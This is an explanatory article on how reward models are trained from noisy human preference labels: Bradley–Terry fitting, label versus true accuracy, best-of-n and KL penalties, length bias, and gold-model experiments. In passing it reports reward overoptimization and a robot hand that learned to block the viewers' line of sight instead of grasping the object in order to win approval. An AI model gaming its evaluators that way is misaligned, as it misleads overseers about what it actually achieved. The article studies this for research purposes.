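# Reward-model accuracy and the recovery of true human reward from noisy preference labels

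## How reward models are trained on preference labels

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that represents how good the response is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models toward qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. People compare responses, and developers fit the reward model to those comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. Christiano and colleagues popularized the present method in 2017, and OpenAI's InstructGPT set the usual three-step procedure for language models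 in 2022.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) discusses it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which applies when a program can check the answer. Reward models are used to score many of the responses that a program can't check.

### One prompt, start to finish

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, produces two responses. Response A recommends blotting with cold water and a little wool detergent. Response B recommends hot water and bleach, which would ruin the jumper, but it sounds fluent and confident. A labeler reads both and picks the one they think is better. The recorded choice is a preference label.

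A is better by any sensible standard of laundry advice. The true reward, written r*, is the hidden score that expresses such a standard. The label is only evidence of r*, and a labeler who has never washed wool may well pick B. Even a careful labeler only ranks the responses shown, and Lambert points out that the chosen response may simply be less wrong than the other.

The developer collects preference labels for many thousands of prompts, recording the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one each time. To build the reward model, the developer takes a language model, usually one that already follows instructions, and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one score. Training adjusts the parameters so that chosen responses score above rejected ones, typically in a single pass through the data, because more passes risk overfitting. The reward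 model can then score responses that no labeler has read, and the developer can optimize the policy against those scores.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Training needs a rule that connects labels to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each response a positive strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Now write each strength as e^r, so that r can be any number, and divide top and bottom by e^r(A):

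P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the true reward is 2.3 for response A and 1.2 for response B. The difference is 1.1, so labelers choose A with probability σ(1.1) = 1/(1 + e^−1.1) ≈ 0.75, and about one label in four is wrong. The probability of choosing the better response falls to 0.55 if the difference is 0.2 and rises to 0.90 if it is 2.2.

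To fit the reward model, the developer puts its scores in place of r* and minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes the procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences". Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Here, the outcome is whether A won, and the predictor is the gap between the two scores.

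Noisy labels keep the loss from always favoring a wider gap between the two scores. If the wine question has 100 labels, 75 for A and 25 for B, the average loss is 0.69 when the reward model scores A and B equally. The loss falls to 0.56 when A scores 1.1 higher, but rises to 0.80 when A scores 3 higher, because each of the 25 labels for B then adds a large loss. The best fit is the gap of about 1.1, where the predicted probability that A is preferred matches the observed 75%.

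Zhao proves that adding the same constant to the scores of every response to a prompt leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between those scores matter. A developer therefore cannot tell which answer is better in absolute terms from a score of 4 on the wine question and 2 on a question about tax law. Instead, developers usually check a reward model by how it orders the responses within each pair.

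### Label accuracy and true accuracy

To check the reward model, the developer holds back some labeled pairs and measures label accuracy, the share of those pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the response the labeler chose. True accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model agrees with the order given by r*. Wrong labels are common, and they make the two measures differ.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their own comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they repeated the choice in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). The sample is small, and the rate at which people contradict themselves is not quite the flip rate (the share of labels that contradict the true order), since either answer may be the wrong one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward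 optimization* (2026) measured a flip rate directly by simulating 300,000 labels under Bradley–Terry noise, and 33.6% of them differed from their noiseless versions. That figure depends on how close together the simulated rewards were, so it doesn't measure how often people err, but it shows that three in ten labels can be wrong without careless labelers if many pairs have similar rewards.

The table below has ten made-up pairs. Three of the labels are wrong, on pairs 3, 6 and 9.

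| Pair | Better by true reward | Label | Higher score from reward model | Agrees with label | Agrees with true order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | yes | yes |
| 2 | B | B | B | yes | yes |
| 3 | A | B | A | no | yes |
| 4 | B | B | B | yes | yes |
| 5 | A | A | B | no | no |
| 6 | B | A | B | no | yes |
| 7 | A | A | A | yes | yes |
| 8 | B | B | B | yes | yes |
| 9 | A | B | B | yes | no |
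| 10 | A | A | A | yes | yes |

The reward model's label accuracy is 7 out of 10, and its true accuracy is 8 out of 10. On pairs 3 and 6, the model is right and the label is wrong, so label accuracy counts the model's choices as errors. On pair 9, the model makes the same mistake as the labeler, so label accuracy counts its choice as correct. Pair 5 is the only pair where the model disagrees with the label and is wrong.

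If three in ten preference labels are wrong, reward models with the same 70% label accuracy can differ widely in true accuracy. A model that orders every pair correctly has 70% label accuracy and 100% true accuracy. A model that matches all three wrong labels and misjudges three of the correctly labeled pairs also has 70% label accuracy, but its true accuracy is 40%. True accuracies of 60% and 80% are also possible. In practice, the developer has only the labels, not the true order, and so cannot calculate true accuracy.

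Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use pairwise error, a formal counterpart of true accuracy. It measures how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two responses drawn at random from the starting policy is better, counting half a disagreement when only one of the two rewards scores the responses equally. Without ties, pairwise error is one minus true accuracy. The definition fixes the source of the pairs, and the same reward model can have a different error on pairs from another source.

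### Optimizing a policy against the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses to the prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 16, the user with the stained jumper sees whichever of the sixteen responses the reward model ranks highest. This method doesn't change the policy's parameters.

Selection still changes the distribution of responses, and researchers measure the change with KL divergence. For each response sampled from the optimized policy, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many responses. It is zero if the two policies are the same. If the optimized policy gave only the better half of the starting policy's responses, in their old proportions, each would be twice as probable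 and the KL divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69.

For best-of-n the usual formula is:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy can be calculated from each response's rank u, the share of the starting policy's responses that score below it. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), since any of the n can be the best and the other n−1 must then rank below it. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor for the best draw. Since log u then averages −1/n, the KL divergence equals log n − (n−1)/n. This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64, so each further unit of KL takes more draws than the last.

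Many papers state the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with only two possible responses, both equally likely. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to include a repeat, which is usually the case for long free-form responses but often not for one-word answers.

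Policy-gradient training changes the parameters themselves. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens (the pieces of text that a language model emits) of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less so. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common version, limits the size of each update. Developers usually also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

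objective = average reward-model score − β × KL divergence

The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from its starting point. Zhao shows that the policy that maximizes this objective gives each response its starting probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, a score advantage of 1.1 over another response triples the odds of the higher-scoring one against the other. With β = 0.1, the same advantage multiplies the odds about 60,000-fold, so small errors in the scores become very large changes in behavior. According to Lambert, PPO also tends to move much further from the starting policy in KL divergence than best-of-n does.

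### What "true reward" assumes

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that the Bradley–Terry model assumes there is one function r* such that, for every prompt and every pair of responses, the probability that a labeler prefers one response to the other is σ of the difference in their r* values. This means that quality has a single scale, which is the same for all labelers and doesn't change over time.

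People's choices don't always fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score. A labeler might prefer A to B for clarity, B to C for accuracy, and C to A for completeness, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. Labelers can also disagree with one another. If 60% always want the short answer and 40% always want the long one, the fitted gap between the two scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which matches neither group's preference. If the groups were equal in size, the fitted gap would be zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* makes the general point that pooled comparisons produce a score that depends on who was sampled and how, rather than a neutral "human preference".

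One person's ratings can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. The median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. Some of those differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical.

Sriraman and Block go further and doubt that a numerical true reward means anything beyond the order inferred from choices, because nobody observes the number. They prefer to judge a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its response beats one from a reference policy, which requires only an order. The Bradley–Terry model does extract more than order from choices, because a 90% preference implies twice the reward gap of a 75% preference. However, the accuracy of that inference depends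 on how well a logistic curve describes the relationship between reward gaps and preference probabilities.

Casper and colleagues stress that preference labels record what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. They cite an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object instead of grasping it. The viewers could not tell the difference, so even perfectly consistent labels would have taught the hand the same behavior.

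### What an accuracy of 70% leaves open

How good a reward model's label accuracy is depends on the flip rate. Suppose a new reward model agrees with 70% of held-out labels. If the flip rate is 30%, a reward model that ordered every pair correctly would score no higher, and 70% may be the accuracy ceiling, the highest label accuracy any predictor could reach. If the flip rate is 5%, 70% would be a poor result.

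Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how serious a reward model's mistakes are, because it counts every pair equally, whether the two responses are nearly as good as each other or one is much worse. It also ignores the size of the gap between their scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped a share of the training labels. A reward model with 86 million parameters kept its pairwise accuracy above 61% with up to 30% of labels swapped, but swapping 16.3% halved its average score gap between chosen and rejected responses. Some of this shrinkage follows from the loss function, because smaller gaps fit noisier labels better.

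The reward model's ranking may not hold for responses that the policy produces later. Optimization selects for high scores, including those given by mistake. With enough optimization, the reward model's score can keep rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimization. A reward model that is 70% accurate on pairs from the starting policy may therefore not be 70% accurate after best-of-64 sampling or a long run of PPO.

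## What noisy labels can reveal about the true reward

Preference labels are limited in number, and some of them are wrong. To separate the two problems, suppose a developer has unlimited labels and so knows exactly what share of labelers would choose A over B for every pair of responses. More labels can't reveal any property of r* that these shares don't determine.

### Three kinds of noise

In this example, a prompt has three responses whose true rewards are 2.5 (A), 2.0 (B) and 0 (C). The table gives the share of labels that go to the better response in each pair.

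| Noise | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Constant flip rate of 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Bradley–Terry | 62% | 88% | 92% |

If the true reward of B drops from 2.0 to 0.5, the order stays the same, but B is now close to C instead of A. Without noise, the labels don't change, and they would stay the same under any other change to r* that keeps the order. The developer can therefore recover only the order. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these labels still gives scores, but its loss falls whenever the gaps between scores widen, so the size of the gaps depends on when training stops.

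If the flip rate is constant, the labels don't reveal the sizes of the reward gaps. The majority choice gives the order, and the size of the majority gives the flip rate, but all three shares remain 75% after B moves. If labelers compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts A 0.76 above B and B 0.76 above C, whatever the true gaps are. To infer the order, the developer also has to assume that the flip rate is below one half, since a 75% flip rate with the order reversed would produce the same shares.

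With Bradley–Terry noise, moving B changes the labels. A now beats B 88% of the time, and B beats C only 62% of the time. The developer can convert each share p into a reward difference with log(p/(1−p)), which gives 2.0 for 88% and 0.5 for 62%. Labelers make more mistakes on close pairs than on distant ones, so the rate of mistakes indicates the size of the reward difference, which perfect labels would not.

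*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes labelers who would produce this noise. Each labeler adds a personal error to the true reward r* of each response, A and B, and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of labelers who choose A is σ(r*(A) − r*(B)).

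The developer still can't determine the scale of the true reward. Suppose labelers choose A over B with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is A's reward minus B's and β is the labelers' reliability. A gap of 2 with β = 1 then gives the same probability as a gap of 1 with β = 2, so the developer can recover reward differences only in units of the labelers' noise. The developer also can't determine the constant for each prompt, which Zhao showed can take any value, unless labelers compare responses to different prompts.

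The sizes of the gaps also depend on the assumed shape of the errors. Under the logistic curve, a 99% preference implies 4.2 times the gap of a 75% preference. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the ratio is 3.4. Distinguishing the two curves takes a lot of data. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that A beats C 90.0% of the time and the normal curve predicts 91.1%. It would take roughly 3,000 labels comparing A with C to distinguish these predictions, even if the two 75% shares were known exactly.

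Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of r* selects the same responses. This is true for best-of-n but not for training with a KL penalty, where the optimized policy also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

### Why large differences are hard to measure

If 99% of labelers prefer A, the reward gap is log(99), or 4.6. If 99.9% prefer A, it is log(999), or 6.9. That increase of 2.3 is as large as the increase from a tie to a 91% preference, but it changes only nine labels in a thousand. A developer with 100 labels would see a unanimous vote for A 37% of the time if the true rate were 99%, and 90% of the time if it were 99.9%.

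The standard error of a gap estimated from n labels on one pair is about 1/√(n·p(1−p)). A standard error of 0.1 requires 400 labels when labelers split evenly, about 530 when 75% agree, 10,000 when 99% agree and 100,000 when 99.9% agree. The error bound that Sun and colleagues prove for neural reward models also has p(1−p) in its denominator, and they conclude that labelers should compare responses fairly close in reward.

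Careless labels make the problem worse. If labelers click at random 1% of the time, the 99% preference becomes 98.5% and the 99.9% preference becomes 99.4%, so the fitted gaps are 4.2 and 5.1. Most of the difference between the two cases has disappeared, and more labels won't recover it unless the developer knows the rate of random clicks.

### Errors that labelers share

Random errors average out over many labels, but errors that most labelers make in the same direction don't. Suppose that labelers favor length, and judge each response as if every extra 100 words added 0.5 to its reward. They then choose A over B with probability

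σ(quality of A − quality of B + 0.5 × extra length of A in hundreds of words)

where quality is the true reward. The next table has four equally common kinds of pair. In each, one response is better by 1.0.

| Length of the better response | Labels for the better response | Fitted reward favors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words longer | 92% | the better response |
| The same | 73% | the better response |
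| 100 words shorter | 62% | the better response |
| 300 words shorter | 38% | the worse response |

These labels fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with quality plus a length bonus as the reward. With enough data, a flexible reward model converges to that sum. It then predicts the majority label for every kind of pair, so its label accuracy of 72.5% is the highest possible. Its true accuracy is 75%.

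A reward model that reproduced r* would have a true accuracy of 100% but a label accuracy of 66%, because most labelers disagree with it on the last kind of pair. A developer who compared the two models on held-out labels would pick the biased one, and a larger test set would make that choice more certain.

The labels can't reveal the bias toward longer answers, because unbiased labelers whose standard really does favor longer answers would produce the same data. The developer could compare only responses of equal length, where the length bonus cancels out. Those labels would show which of two 200-word answers is better, but not whether a 500-word answer deserves a higher score than either. To settle that, the developer needs evidence from outside the labels, such as expert checks of a sample of answers.

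The labelers Sun and colleagues describe have no such bias, because their errors follow a logistic distribution centered on zero for every pair. The paper also guarantees that a reward model which agrees with noisy labels will mostly agree with the true order. This guarantee requires a weaker assumption than Bradley–Terry noise, but it still treats the chance of a correct label as a function of the reward gap alone. In the length example, that chance varies from 38% to 92% even though the gap is always 1.0.

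The theorem's guarantee is weak even when its assumptions hold. With one reasonable choice of constants, it requires the reward model to agree with 99.5% of the labels and labelers to be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. Under those conditions, its lower bound on true accuracy is at most 70%. The theorem gives no guarantee for a reward model that agrees with 70% of the labels.

### When no reward fits the labels

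Even when labelers' choices don't fit any Bradley–Terry reward, training still produces one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves which reward training produces in that case.

The wine question shows how the proof works. Even the best score gap left an average loss of 0.56, which is the entropy of a 75–25 split. Entropy measures how unpredictable the labels are, and no reward model can reduce it. Any other gap adds to the loss, by 0.13 for equal scores and 0.24 for a gap of 3. This extra loss is the KL divergence between the labelers' actual choice probabilities and the predicted ones.

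The same split applies to the whole dataset:

training loss = constant + a multiple of the average KL divergence over the compared pairs

Training can reduce only the average. If some Bradley–Terry reward matches the labelers exactly, the average can reach zero, and the reward model then predicts the right probability for every pair that labelers compared. Otherwise, training moves toward the reward with the smallest average, which is the KL projection in the theorem. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

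Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 16 artificial items and a known reward. They generated one set of labels from that reward and a second set with added cycles, in which labelers tend to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. They balanced the cycles so that the known reward remained the closest fit. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned reward fell from 0.24 to 0.10 without cycles and from 0.25 to 0.07 with them. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without cycles, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points with them.

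Training therefore found the reward that fit the labels most closely, and more labels could not remove the remaining mismatch. That reward was the true one only because the experimenters had designed the cycles to balance out. Real labelers' departures from the model may not balance out, so the closest fit to their labels may not be the true reward.

When they don't, the choice of pairs can change the order of the responses. For example, the wine question might have three answers. The short answer gives correct advice and nothing more, the cautious answer adds a warning against bleach, and the bleach answer recommends using bleach. Labelers narrowly prefer the short answer to the cautious one (55%) because it is quicker to read. Once they have read the warning, 95% prefer the cautious answer to the bleach answer. Without the warning, only 60% prefer the short answer to the bleach answer.

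No set of three scores matches all of these shares. If labelers compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the bleach answer 0, the short answer 1.06 and the cautious answer 1.43. The reward model then ranks the cautious answer above the short one, although most labelers prefer the short one when they compare the two directly. If the bleach answer never appears in the data, the short answer scores 0.20 higher than the cautious one.

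Which of these happens depends on the policy that writes the responses. If it gives the short and cautious answers equally often, the cautious answer ranks above the short one when the bleach answer makes up more than one response in eight. If a developer improved the policy until it stopped recommending bleach, then collected new labels from the same people, the new reward model would rank the short and cautious answers in the opposite order.

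Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general point that the fitted reward depends on the policy that generated the pairs, even with infinite data. They propose a preference model, which takes both responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers one of them. Such a model can represent 55%, 60% and 95% at once, but it doesn't give each response a score. The fitted reward also doesn't depend on the policy if a Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly and the comparisons link all the responses, because the average divergence is then zero however the pairs are weighted.

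Pukdee and colleagues show that an exact fit is guaranteed if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other. A developer could do this by taking every chosen response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model. The condition fails if someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

Even with an exact fit, the recovered reward may not be the true human reward. In the two-model arrangement, the recovered reward is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one. If the strong model uses more bullet points than the weak one, bullet points will raise the reward whether or not they help the reader.

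### Learning from a limited number of labels

Real preference datasets have few labels per response. Sun and colleagues compare them with a public arena that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per chatbot. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many labels as responses. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so a reward model has to generalize, using features that the responses share.

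The same paper proves that the scores of a suitable neural network converge to the true reward differences as the number of labels, n, grows. The speed depends on d, the number of features. In a typical case, with both of the theorem's smoothness constants equal to 1, the main term in the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(2+d)). With 1,000 features, halving that term would take 2^501 times as many labels. Real reward models learn much faster than this worst case, so the theorem shows that recovery is possible, but developers can't use it to predict how accurate a reward model trained on 40,000 labels will be.

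Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties of the data that matter more directly. The margin is the size of the true reward gap between two responses. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the scores on the responses that the developer cares about. Their theorem says that, with high probability,

true accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × C / (k² × λ)

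for whichever positive k makes the right-hand side largest.

The first term comes from the fact that a reward model orders a pair correctly when its error in estimating the true margin is smaller than the margin itself. If the true margin is 1.0 and the estimate is off by less than 1.0, the estimate still has the right sign. The model therefore correctly orders all pairs with a margin of at least k as long as its error stays below k.

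The subtracted term is the largest share of pairs that can have an error of k or more. If the average squared error is 0.04, at most 16% of pairs can be off by 0.5 or more, because 0.04/0.5² = 0.16. If 80% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, the bound then guarantees a true accuracy of at least 64%. Choosing k = 1 would cut the subtracted term to 4%, but if only 60% of pairs have a margin that large, the guarantee falls to 56%.

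C measures how flexible the reward model is compared with the number of labels, n. For many kinds of model it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so four times as many labels halve the subtracted term. C also grows with the range of possible scores. Extending the range from between −1 and 1 to between −3 and 3 multiplies one of its factors by about 43, because labels provide little information about very large gaps in score. The theorem doesn't specify the constant D, so a developer can use the bound to guide the design of a dataset but not to calculate a numerical guarantee.

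λ is connectivity. To find it, imagine searching for two reward models that agree as closely as possible on the gaps in the training pairs while disagreeing as much as possible about the test responses. λ is the ratio of the squared disagreement in training to the squared disagreement in testing. If it is near zero, the labels can't tell the two models apart, although their test rankings may differ.

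λ is easy to calculate for four responses to one prompt, each with a separate score. If labelers compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth, λ is zero, because adding 10 to the last two scores doesn't change any training gap. If they compare the four in a chain, with equal numbers of labels on each link, λ is 0.78. If they spread the same number of labels evenly over all six pairs, λ is 2.67, and the bound on the squared error is less than a third of the chain's.

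In simulations with the same 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues changed one property at a time. They first spaced the true rewards evenly without changing their order, which made the smallest margin as large as possible. True accuracy rose, mostly when there were few labels and on the closest pairs. They then varied how the rejected responses were drawn. Drawing mainly very bad or mainly very good responses cut connectivity from about 3.3 to below 0.04, and accuracy was poor in both cases. High connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, and increasing it helped only when the margins were already large enough.

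For the paper's test on real data, the researchers trained four simple linear reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the test labels, so the accuracies are true accuracies only if that model's scores stand in for the true reward.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
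|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety-related datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. UltraFeedback, which had the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, did best. However, the comparison covers only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test data. PKU-SafeRLHF also did no worse than HH-RLHF, despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

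The connectivity figures are also hard to interpret. By definition, λ is 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 against its own test set. The measure depends on the single worst direction among thousands of features, and a finite sample will nearly always cover some direction poorly. The margins also come from the trained reward models, because nobody knows the true margins.

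### Training on corrupted labels

Extra random mistakes in the training labels slow learning without changing how the model learns to rank responses. Suppose that a share p of labelers prefer the better response, and someone then flips each label with probability ε. The new share is ε + (1−2ε)p, which is closer to one half but never crosses it while ε is below one half. The majority's lead shrinks by the factor 1−2ε, so on close pairs the developer needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many labels to detect it. Flipping 20% of labels multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.8, and flipping 40% multiplies it by 25.

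In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how far accuracy falls in practice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate one response against another on a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced some of these ratings with random ones and tested the models on two unmodified benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

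A random rating reverses the original preference only three times in seven, so replacing half the ratings with random ones reverses far fewer than half. The second column gives the share reversed among ratings that originally favored one response.

| Ratings replaced | Ratings reversed | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
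| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

In the last row, as many ratings are right as wrong and the rest are ties, so the ratings contain no information. With three quarters of the ratings replaced, the reward model still chose the correct response in 72% of RewardBench comparisons.

Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted ratings up or down by one level. When they shifted every rating, the RewardBench average was still 84.6%. Such a shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie but not into "slightly worse", so it never reverses a preference. The average was lower, at 80.8%, when they shifted only three quarters of the ratings, which suggests that chance alone can move these results by several points. The fall from 84.3% to 80.4% when they replaced a quarter of the ratings may therefore be partly chance.

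*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the published version of the 2024 paper, reports the largest set of tests, with more than 12,000 runs using six language models and two datasets. A gold model supplied the labels, and simulated noise made between 5% and 38% of them wrong. The researchers trained reward models on 40,000 labels and used each one to pick the best of 500 responses. They measured how much the gold model's score improved, rather than the reward models' accuracy.

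The improvement shrank as label errors increased. Bradley–Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, an ordinary classifier did better. It takes one response at a time and predicts whether that response won its comparison. These results don't show how true accuracy changed, because best-of-500 depends on the few highest-scoring responses, while pairwise accuracy depends on all of them.

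Some developers try to remove wrong labels before or during training. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, drop labels that conflict with those of similar responses. They trained on deliberately flipped labels and tested on the originals, scoring single responses rather than pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model explained 64% of the variance in the original labels with ordinary training and 77% with their method. On HelpSteer, it explained 9% with ordinary training and 31% with their method.

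This method works only if most similar responses have correct labels. If annotators shared a preference for longer responses, it would affect all these labels in the same way, so the filter would keep the biased labels and might drop the correct ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise that resembles a real pattern could make the method fail.

They also ran an automatic error detector on the public datasets, and it flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP as possibly wrong. These figures are probably not the rates at which labels were flipped. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, 10,000 SHP labels would be only about as informative as 20 clean ones, but the reward model that Pukdee and colleagues trained on 10,000 SHP pairs reached 78.4% accuracy. More likely, the detector flagged correct labels because it judged responses one at a time, and a response can win its comparison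 without being good.

### New pairs or repeated labels

A developer who can afford 30,000 labels could label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times each. Labeling more pairs is usually better for training, even though combining repeated labels gives more accurate ones. If labelers are right 75% of the time, the majority of three labels is right 84% of the time, and the majority of five is right 90% of the time.

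Three single labels on different pairs contain about 1.6 times as much information as one majority vote of three, by the squared-lead measure used above for flipped labels. The developer can avoid that loss by training on all three labels instead of only their majority vote. Even then, the three labels all compare the same two responses, while three new pairs would cover more features and tend to raise connectivity.

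Which new pairs to choose depends on the reward gap within each pair. In the simplest case, the true reward is one measured feature times an unknown weight. Labels are nearly random when the gap is small and nearly certain when it is very large, so neither gives much information about the weight. A label is most informative when the gap is about 2.4, where 92% of labelers agree.

Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest the same thing. When they paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses, the resulting reward models often failed to improve the gold model's score. Randomly drawn pairs had gaps in gold score that were nearly as small. Comparing responses to different prompts widened the gaps and improved the results, especially where responses to the same prompt were similar. But a gold model scores responses to every prompt on one scale, while people may have no consistent way to judge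 whether an answer about laundry is better than an answer about tax.

Repeated labels are more useful for measurement. With one label per pair, the developer can't see directly how often labelers disagree about a particular pair, or whether they disagree more when the responses are close. A few hundred pairs with many labels each would show both and help distinguish a constant flip rate from Bradley–Terry noise.

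Collecting more labels for the same comparison doesn't correct errors that labelers share, and taking a majority vote makes those errors more frequent. In the length example, single labels were right 38% of the time when the better response was 300 words shorter. The majority of five such labels is right only 28% of the time.

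## Setting up an experiment with a known true reward

Researchers can calculate a reward model's true accuracy by running the whole procedure with a reward they already know. For simulated robots, that reward is usually a formula, such as forward speed. No formula describes what makes a written answer good, so researchers who study language models use a gold model, a fixed scoring model that serves as the true reward. Within the experiment, the response with the higher gold score is better by definition.

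### The five steps

1. Choose the gold model. Researchers usually take an existing reward model that is larger than the ones they want to test.
2. Sample responses. A policy writes two or more responses to each prompt, and the gold model scores them all.
3. Draw the labels. A rule turns the two gold scores in each pair into one recorded choice, with or without mistakes.
4. Train the reward model on the labels alone. The researcher keeps the gold scores out of training, and also out of decisions about when to stop and which run to keep.
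5. Score the reward model on fresh pairs, from prompts that did not appear in training. Its true accuracy is the share of pairs that it orders as the gold model does. With 2,000 independent pairs, a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

Step 4 is easy to break. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) trained reward models on noisy labels from simulated users until each agreed with at least 90% of held-out noiseless labels. This suited the paper's question, which was whether a policy can learn from an already accurate reward model. In a study of recovery, the same stopping rule would hide much of the damage done by noise.

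### The 2022 design and later versions

The design goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The researchers wanted to measure how far they could optimize a policy before the true reward fell. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, 10% of which they kept for testing. The reward models under test had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller models that did little better than chance.

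The labels were noiseless, so the response with the higher gold score always won. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random from the gold model's probabilities, but this made the results noisier. Noiseless labels don't fix the scale of a reward model's scores, so the researchers rescaled the scores after the experiments, which doesn't affect accuracy. To do this, they used a validation set labeled with the gold model's probabilities instead of its choices.

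Even with perfect labels, reward models of every size barely improved on chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold scores after optimization, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

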